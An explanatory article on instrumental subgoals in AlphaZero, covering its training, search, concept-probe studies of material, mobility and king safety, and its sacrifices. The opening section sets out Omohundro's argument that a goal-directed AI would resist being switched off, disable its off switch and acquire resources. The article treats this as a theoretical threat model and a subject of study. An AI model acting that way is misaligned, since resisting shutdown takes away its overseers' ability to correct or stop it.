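# Instrumental subgoals in AlphaZero, MuZero and other game-playing programs

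## What counts as an instrumental subgoal, and how AlphaZero chooses a move

An instrumental subgoal is a state of affairs that a system values only because it makes some further objective more likely. In AI safety, the idea is best known from a thought experiment in *The basic AI drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that a robot whose only goal was to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. Nobody would need to give it those aims, because both would follow from its goal of playing chess.

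*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sets out the steps for a chess robot whose utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so that outcome scores very low, and a system that maximises expected utility will form the subgoal of preventing it. More computing power would improve the robot's play and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it will seek both. It would also resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because that would mean less chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces each step to a conditional. For example, if the goal is good chess, and being off means no chess, then the robot should try to stay on.

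The objective at the start of such a chain is the terminal objective, which is what a system is ultimately trained or asked to achieve. An article in Scientific American applies the same argument outside chess, to a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot has reason to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different terminal objectives favour the same subgoals, such as resources, self-protection and freedom of action. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

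The specialised chess programs that now play far above human level do neither of the things he predicted for the robot. AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind, is the best-studied case. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reported that it won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000 against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs. It has never guarded its power supply, and the reason is plain from its design. Its input describes a chessboard and its output is a choice among chess moves, a fixed list that it cannot extend. Such a list is a closed action space. Omohundro's conditional has two silent premises, that the system has some representation of the off switch and that some available action bears on it. AlphaZero meets neither, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about robots in either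 direction. (Some critics go further: Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) holds that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside its search space.)

In chess, pieces are a resource, keeping the king safe is a form of self-protection, and having more available moves is a form of freedom. DeepMind rewarded AlphaZero for none of these, only for its terminal objective, the result of the game. Yet it plays as if they were worth having. Whether they are instrumental subgoals, and in what sense, depends on how the program works.

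### A network trained on results

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure that uses it. The following account is based mainly on the original preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

For chess, the network receives a stack of 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. For the current position and each of the seven before it, twelve grids mark where the pieces of each type and colour stand, and two record repetitions of the position. The other seven grids give the side to move, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The input does not include the total value of the pieces or a map of the squares they attack. Giraffe, an earlier program that also learned from self-play, received maps of mobility and of attackers and defenders.

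The network has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each of the 4,672 moves that the encoding can express (64 starting squares times 73 ways of moving a piece). The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. The value head gives a number *v*, the expected result from the position, where a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A position that leads to a win 40% of the time, a draw 50% and a loss 10% should get *v* = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

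Training starts from random weights, so the first games are close to random play. The program plays both sides, running a search of 800 simulations before each move. When a game ends, the rules of chess supply its result *z*. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted and the actual result. The second pushes the policy head's probabilities, **p**, towards **π**, the share of the search that went to each move, so the policy head learns to predict which moves the search will explore most. The last term only keeps the weights small.

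The network can learn a pawn's value through the first term, a squared error, which is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome. Suppose ten self-play games pass through very similar positions in which White is a pawn ahead, and White wins five, draws four and loses one. The value of *v* that minimises the error over those games is (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4. If otherwise similar positions without the extra pawn average 0.1, the network will come to value the pawn at about 0.3 in this kind of position. This estimate comes entirely from game results, with no built-in rule that pawns are good, so the pawn is almost literally "valued because it makes the terminal objective more likely".

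Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 700,000 training steps, over about nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after roughly four hours.

The 2016 version of Stockfish that AlphaZero faced evaluated positions using functions its programmers had written to measure material, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and many other features. They gave each feature a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the program added up the weighted values. Anyone can read these subgoals in Stockfish's source code, but AlphaZero's code has no such list.

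### How the search selects a move

AlphaZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), rather than simply playing the move its policy head rates most probable. MCTS builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, giving a value and a set of move probabilities. The search then uses the value to update the running average for each move along the path. AlphaZero computes the position after each move from the exact rules, whereas its successor MuZero relies on a learned model.

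The formula that steers each simulation comes from the program's Go-playing predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. At every position *s* in the tree, the simulation follows the move *a* with the largest sum *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*), where

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

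Here *Q* is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through the move, from the point of view of the player making it. *P* is the policy head's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of simulations that have followed it. The sum under the root runs over all moves *b* from that position, and *c* (unrelated to the *c* in the loss) sets how much the search explores. In the *Chess AI* (2021) version of the formula, *c* rises as the search proceeds.

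*U* is a bonus that is largest for moves the policy head rates highly and the search has visited little. It shrinks as visits to a move accumulate, so *Q* has more influence on which move the search tries next. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) compares this rule with UCT, the older rule it descends from, which has an exploration bonus but no *P*. Including *P* means that what AlphaZero learned in training guides the search from the start. In match play, the program makes the move with the most visits when the simulations run out.

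### A pawn or a rook

Suppose White has two serious moves. One captures a pawn. The other moves a rook from behind White's pawns to an open file, a column with no pawns, where it can reach many more squares. The numbers below are invented, with *c* set to 1 and all other moves ignored. The policy head initially assigns a much higher probability to the capture.

| Simulations so far | Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
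|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Capture the pawn | 0.75 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 16 | Activate the rook | 0.25 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 64 | Capture the pawn | 0.75 | 49 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 64 | Activate the rook | 0.25 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

After 16 simulations, *U* for the capture is 0.75 × √16 / 15 = 0.20. The capture has the larger sum, so the next simulation follows it. By the 64th simulation, the search has found a reply that gives Black strong play in return for the pawn, and the capture's average has dropped to 0.10. The continuations after the rook move have turned out well, so the rook move now has the larger sum and gets most of the remaining simulations. If the averages don't change, the 800 simulations will include roughly 130 visits to the capture and 670 to the rook move, so White moves the rook.

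This calculation has no term for a pawn or an active rook. If the first move gave up a queen and the second castled, the same numbers would give the same result. A fixed evaluation of the older kind would score such features directly. With invented weights of 1.00 for a pawn and 0.05 for each extra square a rook can reach, capturing a pawn adds 1.00 and a rook move that gains six squares adds 0.30, so the capture is ahead by 0.70 before any search begins.

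A preference for material or mobility can therefore affect AlphaZero's choice only through the network's learned estimates and what the search finds. The value head may rate positions with an active rook more highly, which raises *Q*. The policy head may favor active rook moves before the search begins, which raises *P*. A simulation may also reach the end of a game, where the rules determine the score. Training then feeds the search results back into the network. If this position came from a self-play game, the search shares of about 0.16 and 0.84 would become the policy head's target, and training would move its initial probability for the rook move up from 0.25 toward 0.84.

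Such habits can be wrong. A network that overrates pawns in some class of position will, for a while, play as though pawns were worth having for their own sake, even though training never rewarded it for having them. Silver and colleagues point out that MCTS averages over the network's errors, so they tend to cancel across a large part of the tree. This helps with scattered errors, but much less with a bias in the same direction at every position the search visits. We can therefore be confident that the preference arose as a means to winning, but not that it will disappear whenever it stops helping.

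### Four things chess players value

Material is the pieces a player has, usually counted as one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. A player who gives up a knight to take a rook has gained two points.

Mobility is how many useful moves a player's pieces have. On an empty board, a knight can move to two squares from a corner and to eight from the centre, but its point value is the same in both places.

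King safety is harder to count. In the middlegame, a king castled behind three unmoved pawns is usually safer than one still on its starting square with no pawn in front of it and an enemy rook facing it on the open file.

Positional control is command of squares, files or regions of the board. A white pawn on e5, for example, attacks d6 and f6, so Black would risk losing a knight placed on f6, where it would normally defend the king. This restricts Black even though White has won no material. Chess engines score part of this control as "space".

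These descriptions are too loose for research on a network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) treat a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. They took many of these functions directly from Stockfish 8, including its scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The main version of each score is the player's figure minus the opponent's, so "mobility" measures how much more mobile the player is than the opponent. Using Stockfish's functions is practical, but such a study only tests whether AlphaZero's network represents Stockfish's notion of mobility, and the network might well rely on a slightly different one.

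### Four grades of evidence

The statement that AlphaZero "learned to value mobility" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

In its weakest form, the claim that a program has a subgoal such as mobility means that it regularly chooses moves that give its pieces more scope, or gives up something else to get it. In Go, for example, Silver and colleagues published games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself at different stages of training. After three hours, it greedily captured stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of influence and territory. Its terminal objective was the same throughout, so both patterns resulted from learning what wins.

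A program's moves are evidence of its subgoals, but they reveal little about what is inside the program. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Cummins (1986) opens *Inexplicit Information* with it. The designer of one chess program complained of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Knowing this helps an opponent predict the program's moves and plan to chase the exposed queen around the board with lesser pieces. The program does contain explicit representations, but no stored goal in it amounts to "I should get my queen out early". The disposition is real, but it arises from the way the program's other parts work together.

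Dennett's example implies that AlphaZero could tend to seek mobility even though its selection formula has no mobility term. Even a strong tendency to do so would not show that anything inside the network represents mobility.

A stronger claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that its value can be read from the network's internal activity. Researchers test this with a concept probe, a simple model trained to predict a value such as Stockfish's mobility score from the activations at one layer. The version of AlphaZero that McGrath and colleagues examined has 20 such layers below its two heads, with 16,384 activations in each. As a control, they ran the same probes on the raw board input. If a probe does equally well there, its success on the activations isn't evidence of anything the network has computed. They also acknowledge that the method measures correlation, not causation. A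 network could carry information about mobility that has no influence on its moves.

A further claim is that the network causally uses the concept. Researchers can test this directly by altering the activations that carry the concept, leaving the board unchanged, and checking whether the evaluation or the choice of move changes in the expected direction. If artificially increasing the mobility signal raises the value head's estimate, the network uses mobility to some extent in its evaluation.

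The claim that the program seeks the subgoal through a plan of several moves is the hardest to establish. AlphaZero's ability to search many moves ahead doesn't prove it, because the search looks for good values of *v*, and a line of play in which a rook becomes active may score well for other reasons. The network on its own has to be considered separately, because it produces its probabilities in a single pass with no tree.

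The order runs from weaker to stronger claims about how the program works internally, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a network might use a concept in a form that no simple probe can recover, in which case the causal claim would be true even though the probe failed. A demonstration of planning would have to show that the program chooses a quiet move now because it makes an active rook possible three moves later, and that it drops the quiet move when a change elsewhere on the board rules out the active rook.

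## Material, mobility and king safety in AlphaZero's chess network

Most of what is known about human chess concepts inside AlphaZero comes from McGrath and colleagues, a team at DeepMind and Google Brain that included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They retrained AlphaZero from random weights for one million steps, slightly longer than the original run, and saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, to track when a concept appeared in training and in which layer. Their 2021 preprint and the revised article published in the journal PNAS in 2022 differ on one of the concepts discussed here.

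### How the probes work

Some of the concepts are very simple, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Besides the Stockfish 8 scores, the researchers programmed 116 concepts themselves, including whether the player can capture the enemy queen and whether one of the player's pawns is pinned to the king.

The researchers then drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human games and removed duplicate positions. They typically trained each probe on 100,000 of the remaining positions and tested it on 30,000 others. None of these games were in AlphaZero's training data, which came only from self-play.

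The probe for a numerical concept is a weighted sum:

*g*(*z*) = **w** · *z* + *b*

Here *z* is the list of activations after one of the network's 20 blocks, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The researchers fitted each probe by minimising the squared error between *g*(*z*) and the concept's true value, plus a penalty on the size of the weights in **w**. The penalty drives many of these weights to zero, which is why the regression is called "sparse". AlphaZero's own weights stayed fixed. The researchers fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, block and checkpoint.

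A probe this simple can do little calculation of its own. A large neural network used as a probe could calculate mobility from the positions of the pieces, so its success would reveal little about AlphaZero.

The score for a numerical probe is *r*², the coefficient of determination:

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *g*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

where *c* is the true value for a position, *g* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average true value. Suppose four test positions have mobility scores of −2, 0, 1 and 5, with an average of 1. Guessing 1 every time gives squared errors of 9, 1, 0 and 16, a total of 26. If a probe predicts −1, 0, 1 and 4, its squared errors total 2, so *r*² = 1 − 2/26 = 0.92. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average gets 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50% correct counts as zero.

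The study used two baselines besides the probes on the raw board input. The first, probes on the untrained network, shows how much of the score comes from merely scrambling the board into thousands of numbers. The second baseline replaced the concept values with random ones, and the score was zero everywhere.

The board determines the mobility score exactly, so a high *r*² does not mean that the network has created new information about the position. The network's calculations can put the existing information into a form from which a weighted sum can recover the score, and an increase in *r*² measures how far they have done so.

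### When and where the concepts appear

In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues used a probe to predict Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, from the network's activations. They reported an *r*² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from about 64,000 training steps onwards, which means the probe's squared error was less than a quarter of the error from guessing the average score.

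Many other concepts followed a similar pattern. Their scores stayed low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose steeply over the first blocks of the network and levelled off, typically by the tenth block. A second training run from different random weights served as a check. The rise must come from training, because scores were low for both the raw input and the untrained network.

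In the later checkpoints, probes could read the threats and material scores best from fairly early layers and less well from deeper ones. The match with Stockfish's threats function first improved over training, then worsened as AlphaZero grew stronger. For material, the probes' results in the later layers began to decline after about 100,000 steps.

McGrath and colleagues infer that the network computes these concepts early, and that its later blocks either select moves or compute features outside their list. The decline is informative because each block adds its output to the activations it receives, so a concept readable after block 5 stays readable unless later additions obscure it.

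A decline could also mean that the concept is still present in a form too complicated for a weighted sum to capture. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) offers some evidence against this, though from a different chess network and different concepts. It compares three kinds of probe, including a small neural network that reads the activations for the whole input at once. Human concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers with all three, although a more powerful probe might recover them.

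*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) also gives some independent support for the idea that deep layers do more specialised work. Litman studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the player's strength as an input, and disabled its components one at a time to see which affected a move. As the strength setting rose, the average depth of the components that mattered increased for every type of move measured, and most for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen together. But Maia-3 learned from human moves, so it cannot show which preferences arise from training on game results alone.

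One concept, whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move, became easier to read all the way through AlphaZero's network. Detecting such a threat requires looking one move ahead.

The researchers also examined the largest errors of the probe for the total score and found 12 positions where its prediction was far better for White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that the discrepancy comes from how the two programs search. Stockfish's search continues through an unfinished exchange until the captures are over, so its evaluation function can count the queen as still on the board. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange and rely on the network's estimate, so the network has to account for the capture in advance. If they are right, AlphaZero's network has learned something closer to the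 material that will survive the next few moves than to a count of the pieces. One would expect this of a program that learned the value of pieces from the results of games, since a queen about to be captured does little to help its owner win.

### Predicting the value head from the concepts

A probe can show that the network carries information about mobility without showing whether the network treats mobility as good, bad or irrelevant. The second experiment therefore starts from the concepts and tries to predict the output of the value head, AlphaZero's estimate of the result:

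*v̂* = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*)

Each *c* is the score of one concept, and each *w* is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions to bring *v̂* as close as possible to AlphaZero's *v*. They divided each concept's score by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the score typically varies, so that the weights are comparable. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and +1, and AlphaZero's value head ends with the same function.

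As an invented example, suppose the fitted weights were 0.8 for material, 0.3 for king safety, 0.2 for mobility and zero for everything else. In one position, the player is one standard deviation ahead in material, one behind in king safety and half a standard deviation ahead in mobility. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the estimate is tanh(0.6), or about 0.54, a clear advantage. Another standard deviation of mobility would raise the sum to 0.8 and the estimate to 0.66. If the player were already winning easily, with a sum of 2.0, the same gain in mobility would only raise the estimate from 0.96 to 0.98.

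The flattening comes from the formula the researchers chose, so it isn't a discovery about AlphaZero. It does make sense for something valued as a means, because extra mobility can add little to a game that is already won.

The researchers first applied the formula to the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, using only positions where these numbers were unequal. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives a value in pawns. By 128,000 training steps, the values had settled close to the conventional ones, which AlphaZero had never been given.

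The formula was then fitted to six broader Stockfish scores. The 2022 article repeats this analysis over three training runs, with the following results.

| Concept | When its weight first differs clearly from zero | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 2,000 steps | Mostly learned between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, then refined |
| Space | 2,000 steps | See below |
| King safety, threats, mobility | After 8,000 steps | Substantial increase only from about 32,000 steps |
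| Imbalance (a correction for particular combinations of pieces) | 32,000 steps | Soon returns to about zero |

Of the forms of positional control, the evidence is least secure for what Stockfish calls space, the concept on which the two versions differ. In the preprint, material gains weight from about 16,000 steps and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000, while space appears late and remains weak. In the later analysis, which is more reliable on timing because it covers more training runs, space is detectable at 2,000 steps. This early date does not show that space is important, because a weight can differ clearly from zero and still be very small.

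The other concepts appear in a more stable order, with material first, followed by mobility, king safety and threats. An article on the study from the chess software company ChessBase adds that material became less important later in training as king safety and other concepts became more important. It compares this to human beginners, who start by counting pieces.

The results for material and imbalance also show that a network may still use a concept after a probe's score for it drops in the later layers. Probes can detect imbalance early in the network but not in the last block, and it has almost no weight in the value formula. The researchers reasonably infer that imbalance plays no direct part in the evaluation. Material also fades in the later layers, yet it strongly predicts the value head's output. The value head receives only the activations of the last block, so any information about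 material that affects the evaluation must still be present there in some form. Perhaps the network has merged material with other considerations, so that a probe can no longer separate it out.

### Kramnik's assessment and the choice of openings

The researchers also had four checkpoints play each other, with 100 games per pairing. Kramnik studied the games before seeing any of the other results, so the probe results could not have influenced his assessment.

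The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games. Kramnik thought the weaker version had only a crude understanding of what pieces were worth. In complex positions it entered exchanges that lost material, and the stronger version took advantage.

The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety in positions with unequal material. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks against its king, including those for which its opponent had sacrificed material, and overestimated its own attacks.

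King safety was again a factor in the last pairing, between the versions at 64,000 and 128,000 steps. The stronger version could often tell which attacks would fail. It sometimes accepted the material its opponent offered, defended successfully and won with the extra pieces. The article gives 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for this pairing, which adds up to only 80 games.

The order Kramnik describes, with material first and king safety later, agrees with the value formula. But this is one expert's judgement, and he noted that the 64,000-step version seemed somewhat better at everything, so it is harder to attribute its wins to a single concept.

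The network's choice of openings changed over the same period. For the first 25,000 training steps, the policy head gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. Around 30,000 steps, it quickly shifted toward the two classical first moves, which advance the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to the king's pawn move rose from 20% to 80%.

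White cannot capture anything on the first move, so a preference for one first move over another must come from what the move leads to. Advancing the king's pawn, for example, opens lines for the queen and a bishop. McGrath and colleagues note that the value head began to use material and mobility during the same period, and suggest that the network needed these concepts before it could recognise a good opening. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not show that one development caused the other.

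Separate training runs did not always favor the same openings. In one Ruy Lopez position, grandmasters consider two replies for Black about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two runs strongly preferred the other reply. Piece values, however, were close to the conventional ones across three runs. It seems that training produces the same valuation where the game clearly rewards it, but can arbitrarily favor one move when two are equally good. The agreement on piece values falls short of instrumental convergence because every run had the same terminal objective.

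### From readable concepts to instrumental values

The probes alone cannot establish that AlphaZero learned to value material, mobility and king safety as means to winning, because they measure correlation, not causation. Concept-based methods for testing causation already existed, but they require an assumed causal diagram, and the researchers preferred not to risk misrepresenting the network's internal mechanism.

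The value formula shows that AlphaZero's estimate tends to be higher when the player has more mobility, even after allowing for material, king safety and the other scores in the formula. But the formula doesn't use the network's activations, so it can't establish that AlphaZero relies on mobility itself. Stockfish's mobility score would still receive a positive weight if AlphaZero relied on another feature that usually accompanies mobility, such as the number of good squares available to its worst piece.

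Another difficulty is that the value head may give weight to a feature that isn't a means to winning. It learns to predict results, and a symptom of winning can predict a result as well as a cause can. A player who is winning for other reasons often has more active pieces, so mobility could gain weight without contributing to any victories. Self-play partly corrects this. If the value head overrated active pieces, the search would steer towards positions where the pieces were active but the game was not going well. AlphaZero would lose some of those games, and training on the results would lower the estimate. Features that still have weight after a million training steps therefore probably help to win, at least in the kinds of position that self-play often reaches.

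The study is also limited by its use of Stockfish's definitions. McGrath and colleagues chose them because they are easy to compute and allow comparison with earlier work on AlphaZero. An Alignment Forum post, *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, praises the study but raises the concern that its approach will be hard to extend to fields where nobody can write such definitions reliably. Even in chess, testing for a list of human concepts can only reveal what people already know to look for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes this as a bias and reports a search of the network for concepts that humans lack.

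The original study began to look for patterns in the network's activations without starting from a list of concepts. It used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the activations down into a smaller number of recurring patterns. Some of these were recognisable, such as threats from the opponent's pieces, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. So although AlphaZero represents mobility, much of its evaluation may depend on things that have no name in chess.

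Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the same Stockfish scores to study preferences in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that trains in the same way as AlphaZero. They passed each layer's activations through the network's final stages to obtain the move probabilities that the layer would produce by itself. For each legal move, they calculated how much it would change the score for a concept such as king safety, then averaged these changes, weighted by the move probabilities. If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to a move that reduces it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1.

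The early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. The later layers shifted towards protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers altered the activations to weaken this preference for safety, the network chose different moves. This suggests that something related to king safety affects its decisions, and the AlphaZero study could not provide evidence of that kind. However, Sandmann and colleagues describe the Stockfish scores as proxies and do not claim to have found how the network represents safety. They also ran the causal experiments on only one Leela network, whose architecture differs from AlphaZero's.

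The AlphaZero probes and value formula apply only to the network, without the search. If the network underrates an active rook, the search can still find that activating the rook wins, and AlphaZero will then do so. AlphaZero can therefore regularly pursue a concept that has a small weight in the value formula. It can also give up a piece despite a large weight on material, if the search finds enough in return.

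## Giving up material: AlphaZero's sacrifices and its piece values under changed rules

If AlphaZero values a knight only as a means to winning, it should stop valuing the knight when the knight no longer helps it win. A program that valued pieces for themselves would hold on to them even then. There are two ways to test this. One is to find positions where material matters less than usual and see whether AlphaZero gives it up. The other is to change the rules so that a piece becomes more or less useful throughout the game, retrain AlphaZero, and see whether the piece's value changes.

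### Sacrifices against Stockfish

A sacrifice in chess is a deliberate loss of material in return for something else, such as an attack on the king. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the full match results against Stockfish, reports the grandmaster Matthew Sadler's observations on the program's style. Sadler had analysed thousands of its games with Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master. In his view, the program makes its own pieces as active and mobile as possible and restricts its opponent's. It also seems to value material less than is usual, and will give some up early in the game for gains that come only much later.

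*Game Changer*, by Sadler and Regan, has two chapters on piece mobility and another on sacrifices for "time, space and damage". AlphaZero seems to be more careful with the safety of its own king than with material. According to Keene's (2019) review of the book, also titled *Game changer*, Sadler and Regan compare AlphaZero's style to that of the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who attacked and sacrificed while keeping his own king safe.

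AlphaZero could not have found its long-term sacrifices by calculating every consequence. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, against about 60 million for Stockfish, and even Stockfish cannot follow every possible continuation for 20 or 30 moves. If the benefit of sacrificing a pawn comes 30 moves later, the value head has to rate the position soon after the sacrifice highly enough to make up for the missing pawn. Such a sacrifice is therefore evidence about how the network values positions as well as about the search.

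Sadler's observation is compatible with the finding by McGrath and colleagues that AlphaZero's piece values are close to the conventional ones. Those values are ratios, so AlphaZero can value a knight at the conventional number of pawns and still give material as a whole less weight. Suppose a formula gives a pawn a weight of 0.2 and a knight a weight of 0.6. Halving both weights leaves the knight worth three pawns, but a fixed bonus for an active rook then counts for twice as much relative to material.

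Sadler's account is an expert's impression of how AlphaZero plays, so it is evidence of the weakest grade.

### Searching the network for plans

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that motivate a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, distinguishes terminal from instrumental goals, as the AI safety literature does. Its method starts from the assumption that every plan has the same terminal goal, the best possible result, and that in a particular position it also has instrumental goals, such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board.

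For any position, AlphaZero's search produces a best continuation and many inferior ones. The researchers recorded the network's activations after each move of the best line and of an inferior line. They then looked for a list of weights, **v**, that gives the better line a higher score at every step:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every move *t* up to *T*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the list of activations at one layer after move *t* of the best line, **z**ₜ⁻ is the same for the inferior line, and *T* is the length of the line. The term ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and minimising it keeps **v** sparse, as in the probes of McGrath and colleagues. (A list of zeros would satisfy the formula as it stands, so the better line has to win by some margin for the comparison to be useful.)

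Suppose a layer has only three activations and the margin is 1. After the first move, the activations are (2, 5, 1) in the best line and (1, 5, 2) in the inferior one. After the second move, they are (4, 3, 2) and (3, 4, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) pass both comparisons, because the best line scores 2 against 1 after the first move and 4 against 3 after the second. The weights (0, 0, −1) pass the first comparison, with −1 against −2, but fail the second, with −2 against −1. The first activation may therefore represent whatever the best line increases.

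Each additional comparison rules out more candidates, so the researchers added inferior lines that branch off at later moves. A plan can also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and they reversed the inequality for those plans. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

This procedure doesn't use material, space or any other human concept, so it can find ideas that aren't in any list of Stockfish scores. But a vector might fit only one position, or represent an idea that every grandmaster already knows. To find less familiar ideas, the researchers started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. They then filtered the vectors in two steps.

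The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to another network. For each concept's vector, the researchers collected other positions in which it also separated the best line from an inferior one. As the student, they used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. One student, a checkpoint from 16,000 training steps, learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of positions as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

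The second filter selected for novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from the activations that AlphaZero's own games produce, and another set from those of human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the human patterns could, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

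The teaching results raise a doubt about how specific the concepts are. Students trained on the positions for one concept also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and by more than students trained on random positions. They improved faster on the concept itself, so the vectors capture something specific. But some vectors may have worked partly because they picked out positions that are instructive in general.

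### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told the grandmasters what the concepts were.

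All four solved a larger share of the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's lines. One went from 0 to 5 correct answers out of 12, another from 4 to 7 out of 12, a third from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

The journal article calls this a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four grandmasters. An answer counted as "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's move, and no comparison group practised on unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. If they did learn the concepts, at least some of AlphaZero's unusual choices follow patterns that carry over from one position to another, as one would expect if it regularly pursues certain kinds of advantage.

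### Space before the recapture

In one of the puzzles reported by Schut and colleagues, White can recapture material on move 18. Most players would do so without much thought, to restore the balance of pieces. AlphaZero first advances a pawn to a4, at the edge of the board, and recaptures afterward. The pawn attacks the square b5, which leaves Black's pieces less room on that side.

AlphaZero's search rates the positions that follow a4 more highly than those that follow the recapture, whereas a program that counted pieces after each move would score the recapture as a gain and a4 as nothing. Postponing a recapture loses little if the piece will still be there a move later, but the chance to gain space may disappear. The grandmaster who studied this concept did not learn it.

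In this example White only delays taking the material back, so a program that strongly preferred material might play the same way if it searched far enough. A queen sacrifice from another puzzle is better evidence that material can lose its value altogether.

In that position the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king slightly weaker. A few moves later in AlphaZero's main line, White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop, giving up nine points for six. White has no immediate checkmate and goes on bringing out the other pieces.

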